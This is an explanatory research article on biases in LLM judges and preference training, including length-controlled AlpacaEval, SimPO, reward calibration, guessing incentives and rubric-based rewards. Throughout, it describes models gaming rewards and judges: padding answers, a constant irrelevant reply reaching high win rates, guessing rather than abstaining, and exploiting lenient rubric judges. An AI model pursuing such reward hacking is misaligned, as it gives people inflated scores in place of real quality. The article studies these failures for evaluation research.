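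The reward model may explain part of the gain. It was trained on GPT-4's rankings, and a GPT-4 model also judges AlpacaEval, so training and evaluation favored many of the same qualities. The early improvement looks real, since Arena-Hard scores rose with it, but the claim to have matched GPT-4 holds only for AlpacaEval.

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, have better evidence, because people also judged their best model. SimPO is a variant of DPO that scores an answer by its average log-probability per token:

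$$r(x,y)=\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi(y\mid x)$$

Training pushes the preferred answer's score above the rejected one's by at least a fixed margin. Dividing by the length $|y|$ stops the model from gaining just by making long answers more likely. When Meng and colleagues left out this division for one Mistral model, its answers grew from 1,868 to 2,345 characters and its length-controlled win rate fell from 21.5% to 11.9%.

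Their best model started from Google's Gemma 2 9B. SimPO raised the model's length-controlled win rate from 51.1% to 72.4% and its Arena-Hard score from 40.8% to 59.1%, while its mathematics and general knowledge scores hardly changed. Meng and colleagues used only automatic metrics during development, then submitted the finished model to Chatbot Arena. In September 2024 it ranked 25th, up from 36th for the original Gemma, and first among models with fewer than ten billion parameters.

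The voters confirmed that the model had improved, though by less than its score suggests. A score of 72.4%, 17 points above the April 2024 GPT-4 Turbo, would make it one of the best models in the world, but it placed 25th.

Training Llama 3 8B with SimPO produced a similar gain but weakened other abilities. Its length-controlled win rate rose from 26.0% to 53.7%, while its accuracy fell from 78.5% to 57.4% on GSM8K, a mathematics test, and from 61.7% to 54.9% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. A lower learning rate gave a win rate of 44.6% and left both abilities nearly intact. The higher rate therefore added about nine points on AlpacaEval but lost about 20 in mathematics. The developers could not have detected that loss from the AlpacaEval score, and they investigated after users complained.

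### Weaknesses apart from length

Length control does not change the judge's individual verdicts, so it cannot correct verdicts that are wrong for other reasons. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) reports that a system giving the same irrelevant reply to every instruction could reach a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%, 14 points above the best SimPO model. A high score alone therefore does not show that a model answers questions.

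AlpacaEval's developers warn on their *AlpacaEval Leaderboard* that the corrected score may favour models fine-tuned on GPT-4's outputs. Such a model can pick up the judge's habits of wording and structure, and the regression corrects only for length. A reward model trained on GPT-4's rankings, like the one Liu and colleagues used, could pass on similar preferences.

### Taking length out of the reward

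If a reward model likes long answers, correcting the final score comes too late, because training has already pursued the wrong target. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, correct the reward itself, without retraining the reward model. They assume that each reward is the sum of a true reward and a bonus that depends only on length:

$$R(x,y)=R^*(x,y)+b(|y|)$$

To estimate the bonus, they fit a smooth curve of reward against length to many answers that the reward model has already scored. The curve gives the typical reward at each length. Subtracting it from an answer's reward shows how much better or worse that answer scored than others of about the same length. Calibrating 300,000 answers took 30 seconds on one processor.

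Huang and colleagues tried this on 33 reward models with RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is labelled as better. The best variant, which also subtracted a fixed penalty per character, raised the average score by 3.11 points. Four models' scores fell, by about one point at most. On AlpacaEval's data, the added penalty often made results worse, and the curve alone reduced length gameability more.

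The method assumes that true quality does not vary with length on average. If it does, subtracting the curve removes real quality, as Dubois's regression can. The reward models improved on RewardBench, which suggests that the subtraction removed mostly bias there, since removing real quality should have made them worse at picking the labelled answer.

The calibrated rewards also helped in training. Llama 3 8B's length-controlled win rate was about 9.5 points higher after DPO with the calibrated rewards than after DPO with the original ones, and Gemma 2 9B's was about 7 points higher. This evidence is partly circular, because the rewards and the win rate were both corrected for length. Eight benchmarks, including several with fixed answers, provide less circular evidence. DPO reduced performance on them, but by less when it used the calibrated rewards.

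Huang and colleagues' comparison with Chatbot Arena is also relevant to the original validation. They used reward models to rank the models on AlpacaEval's leaderboard, then corrected the rankings with their own method and Dubois's regression. The corrected rankings usually agreed better with the Arena's length-adjusted ranking than with its ordinary one, as they should if the corrections remove an effect of length that is also present in human votes.

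### The score and its judges in 2026

AlpacaEval is now mainly a historical benchmark. Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, a glossary entry from a software vendor, calls it stale as of October 2026. The official leaderboard last changed on 27 December 2024 and contains none of the leading models of 2025 or 2026. But researchers still use the score to compare training methods on small models. Wizwand's *Chat on AlpacaEval Length Controlled (test)* lists results from May 2026 for methods applied to Llama 3.1 8B, with scores between 22% and 28%.

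The bias the correction was built for has since changed. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) and the survey *Deep Research* (2025) still list a preference for longer answers among the known faults of LLM judges, but the newest direct test suggests otherwise. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, gave the same comparisons to two judges from 2024 and five from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. For 500 mathematics and science questions, they padded either the clearer or the less clear of two correct answers. They then counted how many more verdicts changed than when they only repeated the question.

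GPT-3.5 Turbo favored padded answers, while all five judges from 2026 penalized them often enough to count as biased by Lukassen and colleagues' threshold of five wrong changes per hundred. Every judge had instructions to ignore length, so the result may not hold for AlpacaEval's prompt. It is consistent with the near-zero correlation between length and verdict that Norman and colleagues found among ordinary answers, since a judge can penalize filler without favoring or penalizing length itself. The newer judges were no less sensitive than the older ones to an emotional tone or an invented citation.

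Dubois's regression could handle a judge that prefers shorter answers, because its length coefficient can be negative. The correction would then raise the scores of models that write more than the baseline. But a judge that marks down empty padding may be doing what a reader wants, and correcting for that would make the score less accurate.

A preference for informative answers can also mislead a judge. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) tested models that compare answers to questions about images. When the more informative answer was the wrong choice in 32% of the pairs, the models were right more than 65% of the time. When it was the wrong choice in half the pairs, their accuracy fell to slightly above guessing. So Hu and colleagues' "information mass" is not a safe substitute for quality either.

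Among current leaderboards, Chatbot Arena's style control is the most similar to Dubois's correction. It adjusts for formatting, such as headers, lists and bold text, as well as length. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* shows that the site was still adding models in October 2026, many of them to separate rankings for agents, search and web development. In those areas, the length of a reply matters less than whether a program works or a search finds the right page.

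The Arena has had problems too. In April 2025 its operators said that Meta should have made clear that the Llama 4 Maverick it had entered was a version customized "to optimize for human preference". According to their statement, quoted on Willison's blog (2025), they added the public version, released more than 2,000 of the comparisons for inspection and changed their rules.

This weakens the Arena as a check on models built to win votes. If a developer tunes a model to please voters and the judge favors the same qualities, the model can rise in both rankings without becoming more accurate, and the rankings will still agree. The 0.98 correlation between the length-controlled score and the Arena still stands, as Dubois and colleagues measured it a year earlier on other models.

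## Dubois's explanations of why rewards and evaluations get gamed

Dubois has explained in several talks how scores diverge from real quality. He gives his fullest explanations in a 2024 lecture for CS229, Stanford's machine-learning course, and in a May 2026 interview on the MAD Podcast. He starts with the people whose preferences the models learn from.

### Raters, length and the five-page answer

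In the CS229 lecture, transcribed in Coconote's *Understanding Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Dubois showed two answers to a question about self-driving cars. Both looked fine at a glance, and he was sure most people would pick the second because it was longer. A rater has to know the subject or look it up to tell which answer is more accurate, but can see length and layout at once. So raters reward form, the reward model learns to do the same, and answers get longer the more RLHF a model goes through. He told the students this is why ChatGPT's answers were so long.

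Carelessness doesn't fully explain why the crowdworkers reached only 66% agreement. AlpacaFarm's five main authors spent about three hours discussing how to label the answers, then labeled some themselves. Dubois says they reached only 67% or 68%.

AlpacaFarm supports the general claim, since its models' answers more than doubled in length under PPO. The claim about ChatGPT is an extrapolation from small models like these, and some of the added length may have carried useful information.

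Dubois described LLM judges as somewhat more biased than people but much less variable. Averaging over many comparisons reduces the variation but not the bias. A bias that the judge shares with people even helps it predict their choices, but it becomes harmful when developers train models to score well with the judge. Dubois said that a person who asks a simple question and gets five pages back will reject the answer, but a judge biased toward length will keep rating longer answers higher.

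This suggests another reason, besides consistent labels, why AlpacaFarm found no downturn with the single GPT-4 judge. GPT-4 also graded the models trained on its preferences, and if the training signal and the test have the same bias, a model that exploits it scores higher on both.

The best example of the five-page problem is the model that Liu and colleagues trained without a length term, whose long, repetitive answers still beat the baseline's. Newer judges may be less likely to favor padded answers, but Dubois's argument applies to any preference that people would give up once a model took it too far but a judge would still reward.

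### A price on straying from the starting model

In the lecture, Dubois justified PPO's penalty for drifting from the starting model by saying that the reward model is imperfect, so nobody should push its score as high as it will go. The scores are most reliable for answers like those the reward model was trained on, which usually came from a model close to the starting one, and are extrapolations for answers less like these.

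The effect is easiest to see in the model that would maximize the objective exactly. It gives each answer with probability

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

so the reward multiplies the starting model's probabilities and does not replace them. Suppose the starting model writes one five-page answer for every 1,000 short ones, and the reward model scores the five pages 3 points higher. With $\beta=1$, the odds of the long answer rise by a factor of $e^3$, or about 20, to 20 per 1,000. With $\beta=0.25$ the factor is $e^{12}$, about 163,000, and the model writes five pages nearly every time.

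The penalty applies to good and bad departures alike, so a high $\beta$ also blocks real improvements. It also doesn't stop over-optimization. AlpacaFarm's PPO runs included the penalty, and their win rates still fell after enough training. In *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, a talk for the research group FAR.AI, Laidlaw also combines an imperfect reward with constraints on behavior. His opening example is a boat-racing game in which the trained boat collects points instead of finishing its laps.

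### Imitation, guessing and invented references

Dubois traces some hallucinations, meaning plausible false statements, to supervised fine-tuning on answers written by people, which can teach a model to make things up even when the answers are correct. In the lecture's example, a person writes a short introduction to monopsony, a market with a single dominant buyer, and cites a real book. If the book did not appear in the model's earlier training, that training gives no evidence that the reference is right, and the model learns to produce something that looks like a reference.

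In the 2026 interview, Dubois credited this argument to John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI. Schulman (2023) argued in an April talk, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that imitation is not enough to avoid hallucination and that reinforcement learning from human feedback can help. According to The Decoder, one of Schulman's two types of hallucination is pattern completion, in which the output does not reflect the model's uncertainty.

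Reinforcement learning works differently because the model writes its own answers before anyone grades them. An invented citation will almost never be real, so training should penalize it. According to the edited transcript by thetranscriptdesk, Dubois concluded that a robust reinforcement learning process should prevent frequent hallucinations.

A "robust" reward has to come from a grader that notices invented claims, because the model isn't penalized for the ones the grader misses. Dubois says raters tend to overlook correctness, and AlpacaFarm's "Berlinium" answer came from a model already trained with reinforcement learning. The evidence on preference training is mixed. AI Engineer (2026), in its notes on a conference talk, warns that such training can reward persuasive errors, but adds that OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early model trained this way, reportedly hallucinated less than the GPT-3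 model it came from.

An evaluation can catch errors and still reward guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper mainly from OpenAI, point out that most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability $p$ of being right then earns $p$ points on average, while admitting ignorance earns zero. Of two otherwise equal models, the one that always guesses will score higher than the one that admits what it doesn't know.

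Dubois's argument can fail during training because of the same problem. He says in the interview that open-source developers have largely settled on GRPO, a method that samples a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose a grader gives 1 for correct answers and 0 for everything else. If the model doesn't know the answer, all its guesses will usually score 0, and so will any "I don't know". No answer is above average, so the model learns nothing from the group. Occasionally a guess is right and scores above average, so GRPO reinforces guessing.

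An evaluation discourages guessing only if a wrong answer scores less than an abstention. If a wrong answer loses $c$ points, a guess that is right with probability $p$ earns $p-c(1-p)$ on average, which is positive only when $p>c/(1+c)$. With a penalty of 3 points, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. Kalai and colleagues want evaluations to state such a confidence target in their instructions.

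They also find that hallucination can start before the stage Dubois describes. Pre-training, in which a model learns to predict internet text, produces errors even if every document is true, because some facts follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, they expect the model to invent at least 20% of birthdays. So copying human answers may make the problem worse, but models would hallucinate even without it.

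### Evaluations that turn into training data

Turck asked Dubois in the interview whether the use of AI to evaluate AI was keeping pace. Dubois replied that evaluation and training now use essentially the same methods. Both evaluation and reinforcement learning need a set of tasks and a way to grade the answers. Developers will then train on tasks similar to those in an evaluation, even if they never train on the test itself, and the evaluation soon becomes obsolete.

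A test can become obsolete without being gamed, when models have learned the skill it measures and all score near the top. Dubois lists this separately as saturation in his September 2024 slides, and suggests test sets that keep changing. In the interview he was mostly describing this harmless kind, since he attributed the high scores to skills that carry over from the training data. Liu and colleagues' experiment contains both this kind and gaming, since only the first of its three rounds also raised the Arena-Hard score.

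When Turck asked about world models, which simulate an environment for training, Dubois said that researchers tend to keep optimizing for a simulation after it has stopped being useful, partly out of habit. He was talking about robots and other embodied systems, and he wasn't sure that researchers in that field had reached that point. The warning also applies to AlpacaFarm, where PPO on simulated feedback scored well with the simulated judges but not with people.

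It is also becoming harder to use people to check models. Dubois said that models now do better than most people in some fields, so fewer people can grade them, and that a task such as building a website has no single best solution to compare against. He called LLM judges critical for both training and evaluation. Better models make better judges and teachers, which help to train better models, and a large part of his team works on this.

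Dubois relies on judges while knowing that models can learn to exploit them. How serious this is depends on what the judge is for. *Benchmarking and Evaluation*, his 2024 slides for another Stanford course, says that a metric used to train a model must have "no shortcut", whereas one used for published comparisons should mainly be standardized, reproducible and easy to use. A judge that overrates a few unusual answers can still rank models whose developers did not tune them to it. If the same judge is used in training, those answers earn too much reward, and the model learns to produce more of them.

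Dubois still took this problem seriously in his Berkeley lecture of 15 September 2025. *LLM Agents Overview* (2025), a listener's notes, lists LLM judges among the possible rewards for reinforcement learning and repeats the point that human raters find it hard to focus on correctness. Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2025), the organizers' summary, names "hacks" as a bottleneck even for training on questions with objective answers, so replacing the judge with an answer key doesn't remove the problem.

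### RubricEval

Dubois's partial answer is RubricEval, which he presented in September 2024 with preliminary results. An ordinary LLM judge decides both what makes an answer good and whether the answer meets that standard. In RubricEval, an expert makes the first decision by writing a grading guide for each question. Experts are scarce, but each guide only has to be written once, and a language model can then apply it to any number of answers. The project's description, *RubricEval*, suggests that 50 to 100 good questions are probably enough to evaluate a model well.

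Each rubric is a table with aspects of the answer as rows and levels of performance as columns. For a request to write the most efficient Python function that tests whether a number is prime, one row is correctness. A function that handles most primes but fails on 0, 1 and negative numbers would be rated "fair". Another row gives credit for asking whether the test has to be exact. To save time, an expert can write rough notes, have a language model turn them into a rubric in two steps, and correct the result after each step.

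In the slides, Dubois compared four kinds of expert guide for judging answers to hard machine-learning questions: a checklist, a model solution, a rubric and a list of errors with the points to deduct. He reported a significant improvement over judging without a guide, whichever model did the grading. This evidence is early, as the project's description is still missing the number of questions and the human evaluation data. It also concerns only accuracy on existing answers, because Dubois did not train a model against the rubrics.

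Later work supports the gain in accuracy. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a RAND report, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) found that a grader using a single rubric had an error 9 to 25 percentage points lower than that of their baseline graders. *RubricBench*, a set of 1,147 comparisons chosen to include misleading surface features, shows a large gap between rubrics written by people and those generated by models, which favors leaving the criteria to experts.

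### Do rubrics resist gaming?

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on medical and science questions. The reward was the weighted share of a rubric's criteria that an LLM judge marked as met. Some runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and others a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models from different companies then checked the judges' verdicts using the same rubrics.

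Every 25 training steps, the researchers counted the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit but all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Medical: new credits rejected | Science: new credits rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The weak judge often accepted answers that met only half of a two-part criterion or were merely on the right topic. The model trained with it peaked at step 200 on HealthBench, a separate medical test, and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge kept improving. This supports Dubois's hope that better models will make better judges, at least for applying a rubric.

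In the strong judge's medical run, training didn't make the answers better overall. The panel preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but conciseness fell by 2.91, factual correctness by 0.85 and overall quality by 1.02.

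In Dubois's example, a person rejects the five-page answer but the judge keeps rewarding it. In the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, the judges disliked long answers when asked about quality in general, but rewarded them when given a list of things to look for. The rubrics put 90.2% of their weight on things an answer should contain and 8.6% on errors or things to leave out, so a model can collect most of the reward by adding material. As training went on, the answers grew longer and contained more false claims.

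The rubrics came from RubricHub, a collection generated largely automatically, so this isn't a direct test of Dubois's proposal. But having experts write the rubrics probably wouldn't be enough to solve the problem, because physicians wrote HealthBench's rubrics, and those also put 76.1% of their weight on what should be present. One of the four guides Dubois tried, a list of errors with deductions, comes closer to what is missing. But experts can list only the errors they foresee, and a model can learn others in training. The panel may also be wrong about overall quality, since the researchers had checked it against human experts only on individual criteria.

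Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found the same split between training score and quality and tried to reduce it. They trained models with GPT-4o-mini as judge, and had both it and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the same answers to separate test questions. For an 8B model on the medical questions, both scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's climbed to 72%. A constant bias in either judge could not produce that pattern, because it would shift all of that judge's scores by the same amount.

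Their remedy, dropout, leaves out a random 30% to 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step. All answers to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable, but an easy trick, such as a tidy bulleted summary, isn't sure to earn a reward every time. On the science questions, the stronger judge's score for the 8B model fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria removed. The best score reached during training hardly changed. Dropout therefore slows the gaming but doesn't stop it, and a developer who can occasionally check the model with a stronger judge might gain more by stopping training at the peak.

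Both groups worked at Scale AI and used RubricHub and GPT-4o-mini, so their results are not fully independent. But others describe similar failures. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds flattery and self-praise to the list of exploits. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) proposes prioritizing criteria that a program can check, which reduces the judge's role and the model's opportunities to exploit it.
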